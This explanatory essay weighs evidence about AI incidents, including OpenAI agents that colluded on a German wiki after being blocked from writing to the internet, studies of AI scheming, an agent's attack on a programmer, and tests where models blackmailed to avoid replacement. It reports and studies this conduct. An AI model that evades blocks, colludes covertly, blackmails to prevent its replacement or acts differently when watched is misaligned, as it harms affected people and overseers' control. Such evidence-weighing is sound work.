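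The posts also showed fairly clearly what the work involved. Each task was a series of timed questions, usually five, with waiting periods between them. Page titles referred to subjects such as cashiers and construction wages. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the setting as probably a test of hacking ability, but the researchers' report describes a web-lookup task. A reader could have seen which description fit by opening a few of the published pages. The edit history also shows the correct dates, which the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) gets wrong by two years.

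Von Arx and colleagues published their data and invited others to analyse it. They had removed personal information and kept only the posts they believed came from agents, along with the moderators' deletions. Someone who suspected they had misclassified human posts would need to check the wiki itself.

#### Whose agents were they?

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". A name is weak evidence of who ran an account, because anyone can type one. Ars Technica counted 3,700 distinct names, but the number of agents could be higher or lower, because an agent could have used several names or shared one with other agents.

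A hoax would still have been strange, because the hoaxer would have had to write thousands of posts about obscure statistics on a site hardly anyone visited, then wait months for somebody to notice. Another company's agents are harder to rule out from the names alone, since language models sometimes generate the wrong name for their developer.

The wiki publicly logs its visitors' network addresses. The agents' addresses were of limited use because they led to anonymising relays and rented cloud servers. Burlington Electric's laptop had connected to a similarly ambiguous address, and officials wrongly took that connection as a sign of Russian hacking.

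The addresses of people who viewed the wiki were more informative. Von Arx and colleagues found that addresses related to OpenAI first visited on 21 June. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had discovered the message board and probably intervened.

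The first conclusion is stronger than the second. It is very unlikely that so many OpenAI-related addresses visited an abandoned German wiki by chance within days of the agents' busiest period. But the stop may have come when it did because the task was ending anyway, and staff may have found the wiki while reviewing the results. A visitor log also can't show who made the visits or what they concluded.

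#### What outsiders could not see

Von Arx and colleagues could read only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not their private reasoning, which OpenAI holds. They also didn't know whether the task was part of training or testing. They say the agents "colluded", which they define as cooperating to gain an advantage in a way the developers did not intend. The posts are direct evidence of the cooperation, but Von Arx and colleagues had to infer the developers' intentions, mainly from the fact that OpenAI had tried to block the agents from writing to the internet.

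The records also can't support every claim people attached to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, quotes Von Arx as doubting that the Hugging Face hack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. An edit history can't show what OpenAI and others would have done differently after a disclosure.

OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident", and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. According to Nolan, OpenAI classed the incident as misalignment, meaning an AI system failed to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. The European Commission confirmed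 that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when.

This admission was against OpenAI's interest, and it is much better evidence of whose agents they were than the names were. It also supports the claim that nobody had told the agents to use the wiki this way. It did not reveal when OpenAI found out, so the visitor log was still the best public record of that.

The agents were working on a task that OpenAI had set, but their actions on the wiki were more than a test finding because they affected a real website and the people who ran it. The harm was modest. Satter and Seetharaman wrote in their Reuters article, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, that the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told them that its operator had spent hours cleaning up.

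### The search for more sites

Volunteers began reporting other sites within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave an AI agent the published data and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

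By 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman had reviewed findings from six investigators or groups. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Everyone the reporters spoke to agreed there were more than ten, but Reuters could not verify each claim.

The six sets of findings were only partly independent, because many of the investigators had searched for traces found on the German wiki. If Von Arx's group had misread those traces, the mistake could have affected everyone who used them. Each new site has its own history, though, so a match there can still add evidence, and how much depends on what matched. An identical long string of data on two sites at about the same time is hard to explain by chance. A similar username, or a question on the same obscure subject, such as cancer rates in Iowa, is easier to explain. Some investigators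 also traced activity to Microsoft's cloud service, which is used by many other customers as well as, sometimes, by OpenAI.

After the data became public on 4 September, anyone could have copied the agents' names and phrases onto an open website as a joke or to get attention, so the dates of matching posts became more important. A post that the site's own history dates to June could not have been copied from the published data. A match that has no reliable date, or that first appeared after publication, is much weaker evidence.

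Axios reported that most of the finds were only a handful of posts, that much of the activity had no independent confirmation, and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. As of 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The agents may still have used an unconfirmed site, particularly if its owner has abandoned it and nobody is left to check the logs. Readers can accept that the agents used several more sites without accepting every site on a volunteer's list.

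Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites*, reports the researchers' finding that the agents had used other people's access keys to collect data from an FBI crime statistics site. The statistics were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. A headline saying that AI agents had broken into the FBI would have been based on a real event but badly overstated its severity.

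The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did its own investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation announced on 5 October that it had found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. The foundation could speak with authority about what had happened on its own sites, but it said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. A site's owner usually needs the sender's help to prove who sent traffic to its servers.

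### Hundreds of incidents from social media

In a study published in April 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for AI scheming, which they define as a system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users don't share. They wanted evidence from ordinary use because critics had called laboratory scenarios artificial, and they thought incident databases relied too heavily on news stories. They searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, included a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a shared chat link.

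The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and images of these posts and scored each from 0 to 9. The researchers instructed it to be conservative, to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and to mark down jokes, promotions and laboratory tests. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

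Fewer than one in 200 of the posts described in the study's summary as "over 183,420 transcripts" passed the second stage, so that figure is not the number of cases of scheming. Of the 698 final cases, 516 scored exactly 5, which was just enough to pass. The researchers gave that score when scheming seemed more likely than a mundane explanation but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were doubts about credibility. Thirty incidents scored 7 or higher, and none scored 9.

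To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 of the posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude's agreement with their combined scores was 0.77. Claude also gave nearly the same scores when it rated the posts again.

These checks are useful for testing whether Claude reads a post as an expert would. They can't show whether the post is true, because a well-made fake would fool both Claude and the experts. The 0.77 may also be a little high, because the researchers tried nine models on the same 52 posts and chose the best. They looked into the background of some incidents but did not contact every poster, and they say the authenticity of one striking screenshot can't be verified.

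The researchers compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can confirm every report, but a sudden rise in reports about one drug is a reason to investigate it. Similarly, researchers can use the 698 posts to decide what to test, even if some are false.

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold. More online discussion alone can't easily explain the increase, but the increase doesn't show that any given model had become more likely to scheme. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that wider use of agents and more attention to good evidence could have contributed. The final month also began soon after agents on Moltbook had attracted widespread public attention.

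### Moltbook and hidden human direction

Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI, started Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now*. Anyone could look up a Moltbook post, which was enough to expose some of the fake screenshots, but finding a post there couldn't show that an agent had thought of it.

A verified account on Moltbook didn't prove that an AI had decided what to post. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* describes an experiment in which a man named O'Reilly gained control of an account verified as belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Anything he had it post would have appeared to readers as coming from Grok. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom critics accused of overhyping the site, later wrote that many posts were "explicitly prompted and fake", and that people had designed some of them to earn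 advertising money. He still thought the individual agents were quite capable.

There was also good evidence that agents had written much of the site. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* argues that too many comments appeared too quickly for people to have written them all. Its author also asked an agent to take part, and the agent wrote comments much like the others. This shows that agents could write such comments without a person supplying the words, but not that they chose the subject. The article warns that any particularly interesting post might have begun with a human.

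The warning matters most for posts that went viral. Someone seeking attention has a reason to tell an agent to announce a new religion, but little reason to make it exchange software tips. So the posts that reached newspapers were probably less representative of what agents did by themselves than a random page of the site.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The same problem arises with MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. The public could read the attack, but not any private messages between the agent and its anonymous operator.

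Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave this case 8 out of 9, the highest score in their study. They write that the agent acted outside its instructions and its operator's intentions. Their main evidence is that the operator later shared the agent's instructions, which did not explicitly call for an attack. But the operator chose what to share and had an obvious reason to leave out anything incriminating. Outsiders could not confirm that the instructions were complete or that no other messages had followed them.

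Shambaugh examined the case closely and still allowed a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack. The score of 8 is a reasonable measure of how serious the behaviour would be if the agent acted alone, but it shouldn't persuade a reader that the agent did. A complete transcript, including every message from the operator, would be much better evidence, especially if the company supplying the model could match it to its own logs.

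Ars Technica withdrew an article about the attack because it attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Quotation marks imply that the words are recorded somewhere, and readers could have looked for these in Shambaugh's public blog post. The withdrawal gave no reason to doubt the attack itself, which was already public before the article appeared.

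## Claims by companies, security firms and anonymous insiders

Many claims about AI incidents come without records that outsiders can inspect. A company describes what it found in its own logs, a security firm announces that it broke into a system, or a reporter quotes unnamed employees. Readers sensibly ask what such a source has to gain, but rejecting every source with a stake in the claim would leave them little evidence.

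A source's self-interest weakens its claim to the extent that it would have made the claim even if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company would announce a dangerously capable model 70 per cent of the time if it had one and 35 per cent of the time if it didn't. The announcement is twice as likely if the claim is true (a likelihood ratio of 2), so it raises the probability of the claim from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. Suppose the same company would admit to a failure of its safeguards 30 per cent of the time if they had failed and 2 per cent of the time if they hadn't. The admission has a likelihood ratio of 15, so it raises the probability of a failure from 20 per cent to 79 per cent. The company is equally self-interested in both cases, but only the first claim makes it look good. Its silence would be weak evidence that its safeguards had worked, because it would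 not disclose 70 per cent of real failures.

### Is alarm a form of advertising?

Critics of AI companies often argue that the companies' warnings also serve as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful, which may impress customers and investors. Alarm can also lead governments to write rules, and a large company can pay for lawyers and audits that a new rival can't afford. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that the two companies issued warnings in June 2026, including a call for binding regulation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while building ever larger models and planning stock market listings. People made the same charge about the companies' disclosures that summer, and Goldman described a similar bias in research communities that need funding.

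The usual reply is that admitting failure is expensive. An admission can become evidence in a lawsuit, prompt a regulator to act or frighten customers away. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, both were preparing stock market listings expected to value each at more than $1 trillion. Nolan (2026) wrote that those listings could be under threat.

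Rules don't always favour the company that raised the alarm. California's reporting law, for example, applies only to the largest developers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company disabled the models for every customer to comply, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic thought the order was unwarranted.

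Both arguments can apply to a single sentence. "Our model got out of its sandbox" advertises a clever model and admits to a poor sandbox. A reader can believe the second part more readily than the first. For a disclosure as a whole, the two views lead to different predictions:

| What to check | Expected if the alarm is mostly publicity | Expected if the company is admitting something costly |
| --- | --- | --- |
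| Content | The product's power, with few embarrassing details | The company's own mistakes and the model's weaknesses |
| Detail | Little that an outsider could test | Dates, records and other parties who could contradict the account |
| Later conduct | Releases go ahead as planned | The company delays or restricts something it could have sold |
| Outside tests | Results fall short of the claim | Results match the claim |

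Dramatic language and disclosures close to a product launch don't help readers choose between the two views, though people often cite them as signs. Both views predict dramatic language, and both predict disclosures near a launch because companies test models most heavily just before releasing them.

Even a delayed release can be ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability. On 1 September the company said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The delay could be a real sacrifice or a few weeks of free publicity. A longer delay, or one that lost the company a large customer,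 would be harder to explain as marketing.

The publicity argument also concerns motive, and a company can profit from a true warning. The cases below are more useful for judging that argument because later evidence bears on what the sources said.

### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and got into "a handful" of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

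Security specialists complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Reports of such campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. Other organisations can search their own systems for these. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that the US government had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese campaign, while Anthropic published none. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint in CyberScoop, adding that the techniques were already widely available. One consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and another called it "a marketing stunt" on X, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

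Anthropic gave defenders little to verify, as critics said, but that doesn't make its account false. SC Media noted at the time that victims may want to finish investigating before they speak, and that governments coordinate before publicly blaming anyone.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in its report, which ended by urging security teams to use AI for defence, a product it sells. But the report also included unflattering details that an advertiser would have little reason to add. It disclosed that the attackers had fooled Claude about their purpose, and that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so these false claims would have inflated a simple count of the successes in Claude's transcripts. The company says it validated the few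 intrusions it counted, but it named no victims who could confirm them.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is weaker than it looks. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests, and didn't publish the calculation. Several operations per second is good evidence that a person wasn't typing each command. But the share of work done by AI doesn't show who made the important decisions, and people made several of them here. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, experts were doubtful about this point.

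Later cases have made it easier to believe that AI agents can do most of the work in a break-in. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described further operations, and in most of them AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people set targets and reviewed the theft of data. This adds little independent support because it comes from the same company. Reuters provided better evidence when it reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used agents powered by DeepSeek and Claude Code to break into more than 100 business websites, out of over 1,200 targets (recounted in Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). The general claim was therefore more than marketing. But these cases don't confirm that the Chinese state was behind the 2025 campaign, or that the AI's share was 80 per cent rather than 50.

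### The 80 per cent ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) stated in its subtitle that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of its four authors worked with the cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

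The figure spread easily because it sounded exact and had a university's name on it. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) told security professionals that AI had powered 80.83 per cent of some 2,800 attacks, and that the number "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense and that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the methods. Techzine reported that critics couldn't see how the paper had determined that AI was involved in any given attack, and that the paper referred to malware projects that had been inactive for years. MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

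Reporting a percentage to two decimal places doesn't show how the researchers sorted the cases. If someone labels a criminal gang as "using AI" because one member once asked a chatbot to draft an email, and then counts every attack by that gang as AI-driven, the percentage could be meaningless even if the arithmetic is perfect. A layperson can ask what made an attack count as AI-driven, and a paper that doesn't answer that clearly deserves little weight, whatever its authors' interests.

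Safe Security's part in the paper was a fair reason to look harder at it. But the figure was unsupported because the paper gave no method for it, and that would have been true even if every author had been a disinterested academic. Half the authors had university posts, and a respected institution's name may appear on work the institution hasn't checked closely.

Beaumont argued, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that companies hired to clean up after attacks keep finding the same old ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. That is good evidence against the 80 per cent figure. But investigators who know how a criminal got in may not know whether a chatbot helped with the preparation. The true share of ransomware attacks that involved AI in 2025 was therefore uncertain, and the withdrawal doesn't show that it was zero.

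### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, said it showed a leap in hacking skill, and offered it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A commentator quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* objected that Anthropic was praising a powerful model that others couldn't evaluate, and suspected the company of planting "seeds in the hype garden".

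Some outsiders could evaluate the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up over previous frontier models", with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Quinn reported that the institute couldn't establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, was the fullest check. It split Anthropic's claim into two skills, finding weaknesses in software and exploiting known ones. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5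 months). Some sceptics thought the two models were equal because they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI's review isn't wholly independent of Anthropic, because Anthropic built one of the four tests that contributed much of the jump. But the UK institute, which had no product to sell, ran another of the four.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million of credits for using its models, and more searching finds more flaws even with the same tool. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer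 saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. That result is telling, although it is hard for any tool to stand out on a project with few flaws left.

So Anthropic was right about exploitation, but its claim about finding flaws remained unproven. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to a charge of alarmism and answered the title's question with "I'm 50/50 on that." That single probability is hard to interpret because the claim about exploitation has much stronger support than the claim about finding flaws.

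The same distinction explains a more alarming story. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. An anonymous US official later gave a narrower account, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, during a test run jointly by Anthropic and intelligence agencies, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Although the official was unnamed, this account separated finding flaws from exploiting them, which Warner's second-hand claim did not. The official may have wanted to protect the government's reputation, and the statement doesn't rule out that the model exploited the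 flaws later.

People who downplay a danger have interests too. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 security experts and executives told the government in a letter that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted officials to lift the order restricting Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to make those models sound ordinary. Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-5.5 is evidence against their claim about exploitation.

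### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, The Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security startup, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal business systems. Both companies had a lot at stake. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. One of its founders had reportedly been involved in a bitter dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, according to Yildirim. Anthropic needed to reassure the customers and governments that rely on its systems.

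With two opposed parties, the points on which they agree are the safest, since each would gain by contradicting the other.

| Question | What both accept | What remains in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did it happen? | The agents reached some sales, personnel and IT systems through other companies' software | Whether "under 12 hours" is a fair description |
| Was it allowed? | Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside testers | Whether Cathedral kept to the rules and disclosed everything it did |
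| How much did they see? | Some internal business information | Whether Cathedral kept its access to the minimum |
| Why does it matter? | Ordinary business software was the weak point | How serious the consequences are for national security |

The 12-hour figure can be accurate and still mislead. Anthropic said that the researchers first spent several days failing to break into its own software, and succeeded faster after they turned to outside products. If so, Cathedral's figure leaves out those days. But an intruder needs only one way in, and Anthropic's stronger defences elsewhere didn't stop the researchers.

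Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's draft at the Post's invitation. According to a Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Stamos concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem that troubles companies everywhere, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His review supports Cathedral's claim that the weakness existed. But he was reading Cathedral's own account, so his review can't settle whether Cathedral left out some of its activity. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, noted that the report was still a draft and that nobody had named the suppliers.

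The story soon appeared in several languages, including Spanish in Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). The English, Chinese and Spanish versions still contained essentially one newspaper's reporting, with one statement from each side.

### How to read a denial

A denial is easiest to judge when a reader compares it with the original claim and notes which parts it contradicts. Anthropic denied that Cathedral's agents had reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Cathedral had instead claimed access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic had confirmed the break-in, but someone skimming its reply could easily think it had denied it.

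How much a claim of "no evidence" tells you depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral had exploited the weaknesses, Crónica Viva reported. The company also said that its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral came forward. Monitoring that caught only some of one intruder's activity might have missed another intruder. Anthropic had the logs and had looked, so its statement is some reason to think nobody else got in, but it doesn't establish that.

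A denial deserves more trust when others could prove it false. In a statement that Chowdhary quoted, Anthropic said it had shut off Cathedral's access on the same day its monitoring flagged the activity. If that were untrue, Cathedral could show it from its own records. But no record could disprove Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications.

The NSA and Anthropic both declined to discuss Senator Warner's claim. An intelligence agency would usually decline to comment whether such a claim was true, false or half true, so the NSA's refusal is almost no evidence either way.

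### Employees who won't give their names

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills relied on "more than two dozen sources" and named none of them.

That is a large number of sources for a story of this kind, and it makes invention or one person's grudge an unlikely explanation. It gives less support to any particular sentence, because readers can't tell how many sources backed it. Some sources worked outside the companies, and colleagues who have heard the same arguments aren't independent of one another. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The story is therefore strong evidence that some people inside both companies are seriously worried, but much weaker evidence that such worry is widespread among their thousands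 of staff.

The sources' access to information matters as much as their number. Mills describes them as "familiar with the internal debates". People who took part in a debate are excellent witnesses to what their colleagues think, but they may not have seen the tests in which, they said, the models proved difficult or impossible to contain or control. Those would be test findings, and a reader who doesn't know how the tests were set up can't tell what the models were asked to do or how badly they behaved. One researcher's warning that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us" is a forecast and shouldn't be counted as a report of something that happened.

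Employees who own shares in an AI company could lose money by frightening investors, but they may also go to the press in the hope of winning an internal argument. Anonymity protects them from retaliation and also from embarrassment if they turn out to be wrong. Claims from named insiders are easier for readers to evaluate. Fortune (2026) reported that in September a researcher called Marks, who had resigned from Anthropic, said publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks can be held to that statement, and other senior employees can dispute it.

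In the replies Mills quoted, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that it had much stronger unreleased models or that its staff were afraid of them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. This doesn't confirm the claims, because companies avoid discussing unreleased products for many reasons. But the companies would have had little to lose by denying the claims if they were false, so the lack of a denial slightly favours the sources.

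Documents can be more useful for evaluating a claim than either side's wording. In August, an Anthropic report had already described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily and that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This supports the claim that Anthropic keeps stronger models in-house, but not the reason the sources gave, because Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental models that it never intends to release.

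The headlines went further than the sources. Axios's page carried the words "models too powerful to ever release", although some of the insiders thought the problem could be fixed. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) appeared about five hours later and added no new evidence, since it cited the same two dozen people.

Six days after the Axios story, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. A signed announcement that costs the company sales is better evidence than anonymous quotations, and this one supports the sources' claim that Anthropic was struggling to make its newest models safe enough to release. But misuse filters restrict what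 customers can do with a model, so the pause doesn't show that Anthropic's own staff had been unable to control one.

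## Laboratory findings and what repeating them shows

In November 2026, insiders told Axios that their companies' strongest models were hard to control. They were describing tests that outsiders can't run. Researchers publish many other test findings in enough detail for other people to attempt a reproduction, which is a repeat of the test by people who didn't report the original result. Readers who can't run one can still find out whether anyone has, and what the result was.

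Repeats differ in how much they change, and so in what they can overturn.

| Kind of repeat | What it can overturn | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same code, same model | A misreported result or a fluke | Whether the test was any good, since a flawed test will mislead twice |
| Same test, other models | The idea that one model is peculiar, or that all models behave alike | Whether the scenario itself produced the behaviour |
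| Changed scenario | An explanation of the behaviour | How often the behaviour happens in ordinary use |
| New test of the same claim | A general claim that rested on one scenario | Whether the first result was right |

A later test may fail to reproduce a finding because the model has changed, even if the original finding was correct. Companies update and retire models, so a test from 2025 may give a different result in 2026.

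Testing can show how an incident could have happened, as it did when the hospital staff in Tyler reproduced the Therac-25's fault, but finding out what happened in a single case takes an inquiry with access to its records. The PocketOS database disappeared once, after a particular series of instructions and with particular permissions in place, and no later test will show what the agent did that day. If a similar agent with similar access deleted a dummy database in 5 of 100 runs, the PocketOS founder's account would become more believable. If it never did, the account would become only slightly less believable, because the test might have left out whatever triggered the real deletion.

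### Asking for the number of runs

A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so researchers run a scenario many times and count how often a behavior occurs. "The model resorted to blackmail" could describe 1 run in 1,000 or 96 in 100.

A count of zero needs particular care. If a model misbehaves at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 3 per cent, the chance of 100 clean runs in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 100 clean runs make a rate above 3 per cent unlikely, but a rate of 1 or 2 per cent would often produce them. The shortcut, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

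highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a single case | Highest plausible true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | about 14% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 500 | about 0.6% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |

The shortcut overstates the limit when there are very few runs. After three clean runs it gives 100 per cent, while the exact figure is 63 per cent, although three runs are too few to show much. The limit also applies only to the scenario the researchers tested. A low rate can still matter for a popular product. If a situation arose 10,000 times a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30 cases a day.

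### The blackmail scenario

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. When its only choices were blackmail or accepting replacement, the model often threatened to expose the affair, according to the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to managers.

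This could have been a quirk of one model. The next month, Anthropic and outside collaborators reported a similar test of 16 models from several companies. *Good Models, Bad Choices* describes the design. Each model had a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails revealing that the company was changing direction and about to replace the model, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The scenario ruled out milder responses by stating that the decision-makers were unavailable and wouldn't change their minds. The researchers counted a run as blackmail only if another AI model judged it to be blackmail and a text search found both threatening words and the right email address.

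Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, reproduces a chart of five of the 16 models, each run 100 times. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. DeepSeek-R1 did so in only one fewer run than GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, too small a difference to suggest that it is safer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes 79 to 96 per cent as the range for all 16 models, but those figures cover only the five in the chart.

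When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. The threats therefore mattered, and random malice is a poor explanation. The high rates of harmful behaviour can't be used to predict rates in ordinary offices, because the researchers had deliberately removed the models' other options. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* also reports a later test on ten models in which the blackmail rate fell from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent when the models could refer the problem to an outside channel. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

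The researchers released their code, so outsiders could run the test and read the invented emails. Willison found a revision labelled "better murder prompt" in the code for another scenario, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Revising a scenario until it draws out bad behaviour is a reasonable way to search for weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

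Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it had written in its reasoning that the situation was real. This seemed to make the blackmail more worrying, because the model may have behaved better when it thought somebody was testing it. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't assign the belief themselves. A model that was going along with the plot might write both "this is real" and the threat, without the first causing the second.

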